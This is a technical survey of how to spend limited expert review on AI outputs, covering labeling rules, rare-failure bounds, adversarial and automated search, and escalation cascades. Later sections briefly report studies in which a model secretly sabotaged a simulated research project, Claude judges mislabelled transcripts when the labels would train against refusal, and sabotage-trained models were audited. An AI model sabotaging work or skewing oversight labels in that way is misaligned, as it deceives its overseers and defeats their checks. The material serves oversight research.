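For a pair with an estimate of 3 ± 2, the estimate is imprecise, but the whole interval is above zero, so the winner is clear. Zhao and Jun's rule gives this pair a score of 2 − 3 = −1. A pair with an estimate of 0.2 ± 0.5 scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A rule based on interval width would select the first pair for labeling, while Zhao and Jun's rule selects the second, because its winner is still in doubt.

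The number of labels then depends on the margins in the problem at hand, which is what *instance-dependent label complexity* means. Zhao and Jun measure the difficulty by

ρ* = min over λ of max over z of ‖z‖²_(H(λ)⁻¹) / (zᵀθ)²,

where λ is the share of labels given to each pair and H(λ) is the information those labels provide. The numerator is the remaining uncertainty about a pair's margin, so pairs with small margins need the most precision. They prove that for their main algorithm the leading term in the number of labels is close to the minimum any method would need, unless some preferences are very lopsided.

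Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, all with a margin of 1 except one with a small margin ε. Labeling them evenly takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while the greedy rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Zhao and Jun also tested the greedy rule on recorded human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, training only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model. Over 50 runs, the rule led to more accurate preference predictions than random sampling and four other methods. D-optimal selection did well at first but then stalled. Choosing the pairs with predicted preferences closest to 50/50 gave poor results early on and caught up later.

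Actively selecting what to label doesn't always help when the labels come from people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a method for control tasks that mostly did well with simulated preferences. With crowd-sourced preferences, none of the active methods beat the same method with random selection, and none learned the preferences well. Disagreement among annotators may explain this, because the method assumes a single annotator.

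The greedy rule also has the drawback of concentrating expert review on near-ties. Settling a margin of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 labels, even though choosing the wrong answer would make almost no difference. A team could set a tolerance and stop collecting labels once the margin is clearly below it. The theory also assumes that a team can get any number of independent verdicts on the same pair, but an expert who has already judged a proof will probably give the same verdict again.

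### Bias in later measurements

Examples chosen for training are a poor sample for measuring a model's performance. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, an early paper on choosing uncertain texts to label, noted that estimating a classifier's effectiveness from such a sample would require new methods.

The bias can make one of two equally accurate models look better. Suppose reward models A and B each misjudge 100 pairs out of the same 1,000, but their errors mostly fall on different pairs. A team labels the 200 pairs on which A is least certain, which include 80 of A's errors and 20 of B's. On those labels, A appears to be 60% accurate and B 90%, but both are 90% accurate overall, so replacing A with B would not improve overall accuracy.

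If experts review only the highest-scoring items, reweighting can't correct the resulting bias, because the other items had no chance of selection. Giving every item a known, nonzero chance p of selection lets a team remove the bias by weighting each reviewed item by 1/p, as with spot-checks. A team can also set aside a random sample for measurement, as Asghari and colleagues did with 1,000 prompts.

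Choosing pairs in sequence creates another problem, because each verdict influences which pairs come next. The confidence intervals that Zhao and Jun use are valid only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the verdicts. Their main algorithm therefore ends by collecting a new label for every pair it selected and fitting the final reward model to those labels alone, which roughly doubles the number of labels needed. The version they tested in simulation skips this step and uses all the labels collected during selection. It needs fewer labels but loses the formal guarantee.

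## Finding rare and high-stakes failures

A team whose random spot-checks find no failures has learned something about how common failures can be, though usually less than it hopes.

### The rule of three

If each output fails with probability p, the chance that n independent random checks all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

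(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If n checks find no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, which is accurate enough when n is above 30. Three thousand clean checks therefore rule out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000. At two hours each, those checks would take one expert three years, and a model just under the bound would still produce almost 1,000 failures in a million outputs. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for interpreting reports of operations without complications.

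The rule assumes that the expert recognizes every failure. If the expert notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that adding separate bounds gives too high a total. If none of ten kinds of failure appears in 3,000 checks, adding their separate bounds gives 1 in 100, although the same checks bound all ten kinds together at 1 in 1,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) adds that a cautious upper bound can lead to poor decisions later, and recommends including what is already known, such as the failure rate of the model's previous version.

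Checks that find no failures are even less useful for comparing two models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the example of a model before and after training to write more secure code. Two thousand runs of each version typically produced no failures, so it took a few hundred thousand runs to tell whether the training had helped.

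### Dividing reviews between flagged and unflagged outputs

Suppose a model has produced a million outputs, of which 100 are failures. A quick check, such as a keyword filter or an automated judge, flags 1% of the outputs, and these 10,000 include 80 of the failures. Experts have time to review 2,000 outputs. If they picked them at random from the full million, they would find 0.2 failures on average.

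*Stratified sampling* divides the outputs into groups and samples each group at its own rate. The failure rate among flagged outputs is 0.8%, so reviewing 1,800 of them finds 14.4 failures on average. The remaining 200 reviews go to the 990,000 unflagged outputs, where only about 1 in 50,000 is a failure, so they will almost certainly find none. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the unflagged failure rate. That bound allows for nearly 15,000 failures among the unflagged outputs, although there are only 20.

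| Reviews | Failures found on average | Bound on the unflagged failure rate if those reviews are clean | Standard error of the estimated total (true total: 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 at random | 0.2 | 0.15% | 224 |
| 1,800 flagged, 200 unflagged | 14.4 | 1.5% | 315 |
| 1,000 flagged, 1,000 unflagged | 8.0 | 0.3% | 143 |
| 335 flagged, 1,665 unflagged | 2.7 | 0.18% | 119 |

The plan that finds the most failures estimates their total less accurately than random sampling does. Each of its 200 unflagged reviews represents 4,950 outputs, so a single failure among them would add 4,950 to the estimate. The plan in the bottom row has the smallest standard error possible with 2,000 reviews, but that error is still larger than the true number of failures. A budget of this size is enough to find failures to learn from but too small to measure a rate of 1 in 10,000.

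A real team also wouldn't know that the flag catches 80 failures out of 100. Its 1,800 reviews of flagged outputs would show how many flagged outputs are failures, but it would have to review unflagged outputs to find out how many failures the flag misses.

### Weighting by severity

A simple count of failures gives a leaked password the same weight as a broken link. To catch as much damage as possible, experts should review outputs in descending order of pᵢhᵢ/cᵢ, where pᵢ is the chance that output i is harmful, hᵢ is the damage it would do, and cᵢ is the number of hours needed to review it. If each review takes one hour, a flagged output with a 0.8% chance of doing 1 unit of damage scores 0.008. An unflagged change to payment code with a 0.05% chance of doing 100 units scores 0.05, so experts should review it first.

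Estimating the total damage calls for a different rule. *Importance sampling* uses the same 1/p weighting as spot-checks, but with a separate probability of review, qᵢ, for each output. When these probabilities are small, the variance of the estimate is roughly Σ hᵢ²pᵢ/qᵢ. For reviews of equal length, it is smallest when

qᵢ ∝ hᵢ√pᵢ.

An output that could do ten times as much damage should be ten times as likely to get a review, but one that is 100 times as likely to fail should be only ten times as likely to get one. In the bottom row of the table, which follows this rule, flagged outputs are about 400 times as likely to fail as unflagged ones and about 20 times as likely to get a review.

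Both rules need damage estimates, which may be little more than guesses. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore reports the number of failures and the spread of their severity scores, and uses an expert audit of a stratified sample to estimate how many reported failures are false.

### Searching for failures on purpose

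Reviewing existing outputs won't reveal a failure that is too rare to appear in them. In an *adversarial search*, a person or a program writes inputs meant to make the model fail, looks at each response and adjusts the next input. Experts then label the suspicious results, and developers can train on the confirmed failures.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, made an early attempt to find such failures. They wanted to avoid even a single catastrophic failure in deployment, and assumed that people could recognize a catastrophe but could examine only tens of thousands of outputs out of hundreds of millions. They had a language model continue stories and, as a harmless substitute for a catastrophe, counted any sentence in which a character was injured as a failure. A classifier screened the sentences. Contractors tried to write injuries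 that it would miss, such as a line implying that a character had lost a hand, and the researchers retrained the classifier on the results.

Before this training, contractors took 20 minutes on average to find a failure, or 13 minutes with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. Afterwards they took 44 minutes, or 26 with the tool.

Random testing showed no such improvement. People labeled 100,033 random snippets, 2,447 of which contained injuries, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of those injuries when set strictly enough to reject about a quarter of the harmless snippets. The search was therefore a far more sensitive test, but its result depends on who is searching. The contractors' later finds tended to be borderline cases, while the researchers, using the same tool with different tactics, found more blatant injuries that the classifier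 still missed.

### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

Developers can know that a failure exists without knowing how often it will occur in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast that frequency from a small set of test queries. The method measures each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behavior. Two queries that have produced only refusals may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion, a difference that a single test of each would miss.

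Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high these probabilities will be in a larger set of queries. They convert each probability p to the score −ln(−ln p), then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts such a line for many distributions.

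Suppose that the riskiest 1% of queries have probabilities above 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% above 10⁻⁴. If a straight line through these two points is extended, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by 2/3. The forecast is about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the riskiest query were too low 34% of the time across all settings, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

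These tests had two advantages that a real deployment may lack. The small and large sets of queries came from the same source, whereas real users change their approach. Most of the forecasts also concerned one specific harmful sentence, whose probability a program can compute directly, but if only an expert can recognize the failure, an expert has to read the responses.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number of responses that a judge has to read. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered model and correct for the change. If p(x) is the original model's probability of writing response x, q(x) is the altered model's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimated chance of harm from k samples is

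(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ).

Suppose the original model responds harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model once in 10. About 50 of 500 responses from the altered model will be harmful, with an average weight of 0.001, which gives the correct estimate of 1 in 10,000. The original model would probably have produced no harmful response in 500 attempts. In Angell and colleagues' experiments, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

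The result applies to one exact wording of a request. Rewording one request raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would respond harmfully from about one in a million to 19%.

Reichherzer and colleagues make failures more common by reversing the change that safety training made to a model's word probabilities, then extrapolate back to estimate the trained model's failure rate. With about 1,000 labeled runs, they could estimate failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and repeatedly shifts the sampling budget toward partial responses that seem likely to end in failure. All these methods require someone to define the failure in advance.

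### Automated search with human confirmation

By 2026, language models were doing much of the searching for failures. With Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, researchers describe the situations they want to test, and an auditor model plays them out in conversation with the model under test. An automated judge scores the transcripts and passes the most concerning ones to people.

For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for harmful behavior in models acting as autonomous agents, and reviewed the transcripts by hand. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a simulated research project in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other 11 models never did. Zero in 20 runs rules out only rates above about 14%, and only for that scenario. Lynch and colleagues had refined the scenario against a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro,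 and warn that a low rate for another model may result from how they searched.

People need to confirm the failures that automated judges flag, because many are false alarms. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, automatically reworded 97 harmful requests in 1,836 ways and sent them to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. By majority vote, three automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but seemed to comply with a reworded one. Three human reviewers confirmed only 19, or 6.1%. At that rate, reviewers must examine about 16 cases to find each real failure. If an expert spent two hours on each case, finding one failure would take about 33 hours. Random checks would take about 20,000 hours if 1 output in 10,000 failed.

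Many false alarms came from rewording that had made the request harmless. In a sample of all the reworded requests, 89% kept their harmful intent, but only 28% of the flagged ones did, because selecting apparent failures also selected errors in the test. The reviewers saved time by reading the reworded request first, which left only 135 responses to judge.

Only flagged cases reached the reviewers, so nobody knows how many failures the judges missed. Such misses can be systematic. Lynch and colleagues asked five Claude models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. When told that the correct label would be used to train future models not to refuse, the models gave the wrong label 62–86% of the time. A stricter definition of the labels reduced the error rate to 7–23%. Experts should therefore also see some of the transcripts that the judges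 don't flag.

Some evidence suggests that human and automated auditors work well together. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and raised no alarm about two harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they were doing, which made the task easier.

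### Failures unlike those the search was built to find

The main objection to relying on searches is that they find failures similar to the ones their designers had in mind, and the evidence largely supports this. Ziegler and colleagues' training helped mainly against attacks like those used in the training. *AutoPI* (2026), which studies attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, notes that a search rewarded only for success keeps returning to what has already worked. In one of its examples, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a freely adapting attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to stick to one technique. The free search had therefore missed many failures that this technique could cause.

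Adaptive searches can search more widely if they are built to vary their attempts. *CART* (2026) starts with a broad set of tests, follows up on weaknesses and varies later attempts. It found more failures than repeated fixed tests did in every model that had a baseline for comparison. Still, finding no risks in such exercises doesn't mean the risks are low, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

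The usual reply is that a team can reserve some reviews for outputs chosen at random, which don't depend on anyone's idea of what a failure looks like. A reserve of 200 checks has an 87% chance of including a failure that affects 1% of outputs, an 18% chance if it affects 0.1%, and a 2% chance if it affects 0.01%. Repeating the 200 checks every week for a year, with no failures found, would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 3,500, provided that the model and its use stayed the same. At two hours a check, that would take ten experts working full-time. Random checks therefore protect well against common failures but poorly against rare ones, and both methods will probably miss a failure that is rare and unlike anything the search looks for.

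Ordinary use is a better guide to failure rates than deliberately difficult tests. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, has a new model rewrite the responses, and looks for new kinds of failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that this method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time when a failure's rate changed at least 1.5-fold after release, compared with 54% for a baseline built from challenging prompts.

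Real use also provides clues that a random sample of outputs lacks. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses models to look for unknown failures by examining how users respond. An unexpected failure found this way, or in the random reserve, can start a new search, so even one may lead experts to many related cases.

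## Routing cases between automated judges, crowd workers and experts

In a *cascade*, an automated judge looks at every output, settles the cases it can, and passes the rest to a more reliable and more expensive judge. Passing a case up is called *escalation*. A cascade can save most of the expert time, but experts never see the cases that a cheaper judge keeps, so the escalation rule matters a great deal.

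### Chow's reject rule

The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a wrong verdict costs 1 and escalating a case costs c. If the cheap judge's verdict is right with probability p, keeping it costs 1 − p on average. The judge should therefore escalate when 1 − p is at least c, or equivalently when

p ≤ 1 − c.

If an expert review costs $50 and a wrong verdict does $250 of damage, the ratio c is 0.2, and the judge should keep only verdicts that are more than 80% likely to be right. The rule doesn't need an exact value for p, the probability that a verdict is right. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that when c is 0.2, the judge keeps the case whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

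When some errors cost more than others, the general rule is to escalate a case if its expected loss is at least c, the cost of an expert review (*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, 2025). Suppose that approving a security hole costs $10,000, rejecting a good change costs $100, and an expert review costs $50. If a judge gives a change a 99% chance of being safe, approving it has an expected loss of $100, so an expert should look at it. If a judge gives a change only a 70% chance of being unsafe, rejecting it has an expected loss of $30, so the rejection can stand.

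The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the estimated probabilities make a single cutoff suboptimal, and proposes a separate cutoff for each class. For example, a judge that is overconfident only when it approves code needs a stricter cutoff for approvals than for rejections.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every escalated case, as if the expert were equally good at all of them. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) proposed *learning to defer*, in which the system also models where the expert goes wrong. In their example, a model that detects skin cancer is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Deferring those cases to a doctor would be a mistake if the doctor is even worse at them.

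Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the doctor has time for 100 of these 200 cases:

| Type of case | Cases | Model is right | Doctor is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible melanoma without pigment | 100 | 60% | 55% |
| Other lesions | 100 | 90% | 99% |

If the model handles every lesion, it makes 50 errors. If it defers the lesions it is least confident about to the doctor, the doctor makes 45 errors on those and the model makes 10 on the rest, for a total of 55. Deferring by confidence alone is worse here than not consulting the doctor. If the doctor instead takes the lesions the model is more confident about, the total falls to 41.

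In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove that, when all errors are equally bad and there is no penalty for using the expert's time, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on a case. To learn this rule, they add a "defer" output to the classifier. Training always rewards the correct label, and it also rewards "defer" on examples that the expert got right. After training, the classifier defers when that output scores highest.

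They also show why training the classifier first and adding the deferral rule afterwards can be a mistake. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. If the classifier is trained on all the cases, it will probably separate neither group well, but if it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one. A small automated judge may likewise do better if it is trained mainly on the cases it will keep. The gain should be smaller for a large model that can learn both groups.

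To learn where an expert goes wrong, a team needs something more reliable than the expert, such as a biopsy. If the team treats expert labels as the standard, the expert counts as always right, and Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer reduces to Chow's rule. In that case, learning to defer is most useful for the crowd workers in the middle of a cascade, because the team can use expert labels to find where crowd workers do worse than the automated judge.

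Both papers relied largely on simulated experts, and results with real people have been disappointing so far. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 crowd workers on 3,957 questions relevant to AI oversight, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Majority votes of three workers were right 62.5% of the time and the model Sonnet 65.3%, but the two often failed on different questions. A perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either source has it, would have reached 78.0%.

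None of the real routers consistently came close. Shi and colleagues tried picking the more confident answer, using the human answer when the model's confidence fell below a cutoff, and predicting from both confidence scores which source was right. Across 260 setups, even the best rule for each setup, chosen in hindsight, averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. The confidence scores were part of the problem. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. Agreement among the human raters was higher for the right answer 64% of the time. Routing to true experts should be easier because they would be better than the model on many more cases, but this experiment didn't test that.

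### Limited capacity and queues

A fixed cost per escalation doesn't account for how many experts are available. If experts can review 40 cases a day, a team can rank the day's cases by how much loss a review would prevent and send the top 40. The cap should apply to each day rather than each month, because an expert who can review four cases a day can't review 80 on the last day of the month. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) divides the cases into batches and limits how many each expert can take from each batch.

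Cases that arrive continuously form a queue, and waiting times grow steeply as experts approach full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, with one expert and random arrivals, the average time from escalation to verdict is the average review time divided by the share of time the expert is free. If reviews average two hours, a verdict takes an average of 10 working hours when the expert is busy 80% of the time and 40 when the expert is busy 95% of the time.

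The escalation rule should depend on the backlog. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) penalize each wrong answer the model gives, each expert review, and each round that a case spends waiting. They prove that the best policy escalates a case when the model's chance of being right is below a cutoff that depends on the time left and the length of the queue.

In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting, and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing a case in each round. With no waiting penalty, Chow's rule would escalate any answer below 75% accuracy. With the waiting penalty, the cutoff is at most 69%, even when the queue is empty. If no more cases are due to arrive, the cutoff is 61% with one case waiting and 35% with four. The system therefore releases more answers without review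 as the queue grows.

Experts also become less accurate as they tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the expert's accuracy vary with the number of cases handled so far, and sets lower and upper limits on the expert's workload. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method for teams that don't yet know who is good at what. The method learns each person's strengths as the work proceeds, while respecting their long-run limit.

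### A three-tier cascade in numbers

Suppose an automated judge looks at every item for $0.01 and passes 20% of them to crowd workers, who charge $1 each. The crowd workers pass a quarter of those to experts, who charge $50. The average cost per item is

0.01 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 50 = $2.71,

compared with $50 if experts review everything. Suppose also that the judge is wrong on 2% of the items it keeps and the crowd workers on 10% of theirs.

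| Judge | Items seen | Items settled | Cost per item in the dataset | Errors, as a share of all items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated judge | 100% | 80% | $0.01 | 1.6% |
| Crowd workers | 20% | 15% | $0.20 | 1.5% |
| Experts | 5% | 5% | $2.50 | 0% |
| Total | | 100% | $2.71 | 3.1% |

In a million items, the automated judge makes 16,000 errors that no human sees, and the crowd workers make another 15,000 that no expert sees.

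Expert reviews make up 92% of the cost, so spending more on the automated judge is worthwhile if it reduces escalation. A judge that costs ten times as much but escalates 15% of items instead of 20% lowers the average cost to $2.13, if crowd workers still escalate a quarter of the items they receive.

A team can also use Chow's rule to decide whether a tier is worth having. Without the crowd workers, experts would review all 20% of the items that are escalated, at an average cost of $10.01 per item. This is $7.30 more per item than with crowd workers and would remove errors on 1.5% of items, or about $490 for each error avoided. Having experts also review the other 80% would cost another $40 per item and remove errors on 1.6%, or $2,500 for each error avoided. If the average error does $1,000 of damage, the team should therefore drop the crowd workers but leave the 80% to the automated judge.

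These prices may be too low for difficult work. Saketos and colleagues note that cases with low model confidence may also be harder to review. If the escalated items take experts twice as long as typical ones, the cascade costs $5.21 per item instead of $2.71.

### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

The 2% error rate among kept items was an assumption. In practice, a team has to choose the confidence threshold without knowing how many errors it will let through. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a procedure for judges that compare two model outputs:

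1. People label a few hundred cases, usually 500 in the experiments.
2. The automated judge gives a verdict and a confidence score for each case.
3. Starting from a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, the team counts how often the verdicts above it disagree with the people's, and calculates an upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate.
4. The team lowers the threshold step by step, and stops just before the bound exceeds the chosen limit α.

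Suppose the limit on disagreement is 10% and the team wants 90% confidence. At some threshold, the judge keeps 200 of the 500 cases and disagrees with people on 13, or 6.5%. The upper bound is about 9.4%, so the threshold passes. With 16 disagreements, or 8%, the bound would be about 11% and the threshold would fail. Using the upper bound helps protect the team from accepting a threshold because the sample happened to contain few disagreements.

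For a chosen error level δ, the procedure guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

P(judge agrees with people | judge keeps the case) ≥ 1 − α.

In a cascade, each judge has its own threshold and passes along any cases that fall below it. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. The table shows results over 1,000 random splits of a set of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and δ = 0.1.

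| Method | Cases the judges kept | Runs that met the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 on every case | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 where its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set without the safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Jung and colleagues' cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Without the safety margin, GPT-4 kept only slightly more cases and missed the target in more than half of the runs. On chatbot conversations with a target of 80%, a version of the cascade that used one query per judge kept 77.6% of cases at about a fifth of the cost of running GPT-4 on all of them.

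The guarantee covers only the cases that the judges decide. In the summary experiment, someone else would have to decide the other 44%. The target is agreement with the people who labeled the calibration cases, so if those people were crowd workers, the judges can meet it while repeating the crowd's mistakes.

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, limit the error rate across the whole dataset instead. Their method labels every item with an AI model, has experts label the items on which the model is most uncertain, and ensures with high probability that at most a share ε of the final labels are wrong. It treats expert labels as correct. In the three-tier example, the automated judge is wrong on 2% of the items it keeps, which is the rate Jung and colleagues limit, and those errors make up 1.6% of the whole dataset. If a judge keeps 80% of items, a 5% limit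 on the whole dataset would allow it to be wrong on 6.25% of the items it keeps.

To see how the threshold works, imagine 1,000 articles sorted from the model's most certain label to its least certain. With a limit of 5%, the model can keep labeling down the list until it has made 50 errors, and experts should label the rest. Nobody knows where the fiftieth error is, so the team first buys expert labels for a random sample of articles. For each possible threshold u, it uses them to calculate an upper bound on

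L(u) = share of all items that have uncertainty of at most u and a wrong AI label.

Experts then label every item from the first point where this bound exceeds ε onward. The method tests many thresholds but needs no correction for multiple testing. Because L(u) never decreases as u rises, the guarantee can fail only if the bound is too low at the one point where the true error share first exceeds ε.

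Candès and colleagues tested this on news articles that experts had labeled as left, center or right. GPT-4o alone got 38% of the labels wrong. With a 5% limit on errors, the method saved about 14% of the expert labels using GPT-4o and 8% using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Routing each article to one of the two models saved about 42%, with errors still under the limit. On other tasks, using a single model saved up to 60%, with the largest saving on a standard set of images.

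Routing between models has to account for their uncertainty as well as their accuracy. Candès and colleagues give the example of a model that is always right but whose uncertainty scores are always high. A router that maximizes accuracy would send every item to that model, and every item would then exceed the uncertainty threshold and go to experts. Their router instead minimizes the number of items that go to experts. They trained a new uncertainty score together with the router, so the jump to 42% reflects better uncertainty estimates as well as the choice between models.

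### Overconfident judges

A judge's own confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Candès and colleagues also tried asking an expert whenever GPT-4o's stated uncertainty was 10% or more. The resulting labels were wrong 3% of the time on political bias, 7% on misinformation and 10% on attitudes to global warming. Saketos and colleagues had models answer each medical exam question 20 times. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of their two main models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

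Jung and colleagues improved the confidence scores by simulating disagreement. They gave the judge five examples labeled by one annotator, repeated this with other sets of examples, and averaged the predictions. For GPT-4, this roughly halved the gap between confidence and agreement with people. When expert or crowd labels set the threshold, as in both guaranteed methods, poor confidence scores reduce the number of cases the judge can keep but don't break the guarantee.

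Correcting overconfidence doesn't necessarily improve routing. A judge that reports 90% confidence on every case and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which cases to escalate. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, found that human review reduced errors faster for models whose confidence better separated wrong answers from right ones. Rescaling all the confidence scores in the same way makes a threshold easier to interpret but leaves the order of the cases unchanged. Adjusting the scores separately for different groups can change the order. When Candès and colleagues did this for five groups of news outlets, the saving with GPT-4o rose from 13.7% to 16.7%.

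### Drift and shared blind spots

Jung and colleagues' guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. They tested a mild violation by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others, and the judges still met their target in more than 90% of runs. Training is a harsher test because it pushes the policy toward outputs the judge overrates. If the judge keeps 80% of items and its error rate on them rises from 2% to 6%, the share of all items with errors that no human sees rises from 1.6% to 4.8%. If the judge's confidence stays the same, so do the escalation rate and the cost, and the team gets no warning. Candès and colleagues' guarantee applies to one fixed dataset, so a new batch of outputs needs a new expert sample.

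Adding a second automated judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25%. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's errors, both are wrong on 2.5%, ten times as many. Shi and colleagues found that errors by Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. Perfect routing between a model and crowd workers would have gained more than perfect routing between the two models, even though the crowd workers were slightly less accurate.

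### Experts who see only hard cases

When experts see only escalated cases, the system gets no expert labels on the rest. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time at some confidence level, and the system should escalate cases wherever the model's accuracy is below 69%. The first five expert labels at that level have about an 8% chance of all showing the model to be right. If the system relies on that observed accuracy, it stops escalating such cases and never gets the labels that would reveal its mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the labels so far, so the system keeps escalating until it has good evidence that the model is accurate enough. Their method assumes that accuracy stays constant, and their simulated experts were always right.

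Having experts check a random sample of the cases that the judge keeps protects against both this problem and drift. In the three-tier cascade, checking 0.5% of these cases adds $0.20 to the average cost. For every million items, experts would check 4,000 and find about 80 errors if the judge is wrong on 2% of the cases it keeps, or 240 if it is wrong on 6%.

People also disagree more on hard cases. In Jung and colleagues' chatbot data, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on cases that the automated judges decided, compared with 82% on cases that they escalated. A single expert's verdict is therefore less reliable on escalated cases than on ordinary ones.

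Teams also have to decide whether the expert should see the automated judge's answer. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a design in which models settle easy moderation cases and give human experts reasons to consider on hard ones. Results from Shi and colleagues suggest that this kind of help can make reviewers less likely to catch the model's errors, which is what escalated cases need them to do. On questions that Sonnet had got wrong, crowd workers who saw its top three answers with reasons were 20.6% accurate, compared with 36.7% for workers without help. They did better on questions that Sonnet had got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The comparison was not a controlled experiment. Shi and colleagues propose several remedies, including recording the person's judgment before showing any advice.

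### Evidence from deployed pipelines

Most tests of escalation still use fixed datasets. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), for instance, trains a classifier to decide when cases should be escalated from a moderation model to a human, and evaluates it on two existing datasets. In a live system, the judge may also perform differently than it did in testing.

*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes exams that students took by chatting with a language model. A second model, GPT-5.2, updated its assessment after each turn and based the final grade on the accumulated record. When Claude Fable 5 later graded the complete transcripts by the same rules, its grades matched the original ones only about a third of the time. GPT-5.2 matched its own original grades at about the same rate when it graded the complete transcripts, so the difference came from the procedure, not the choice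 of model. The turn-by-turn grader seems to have given too many top grades because it gave too much credit for answers that students reached only after detailed follow-up questions.

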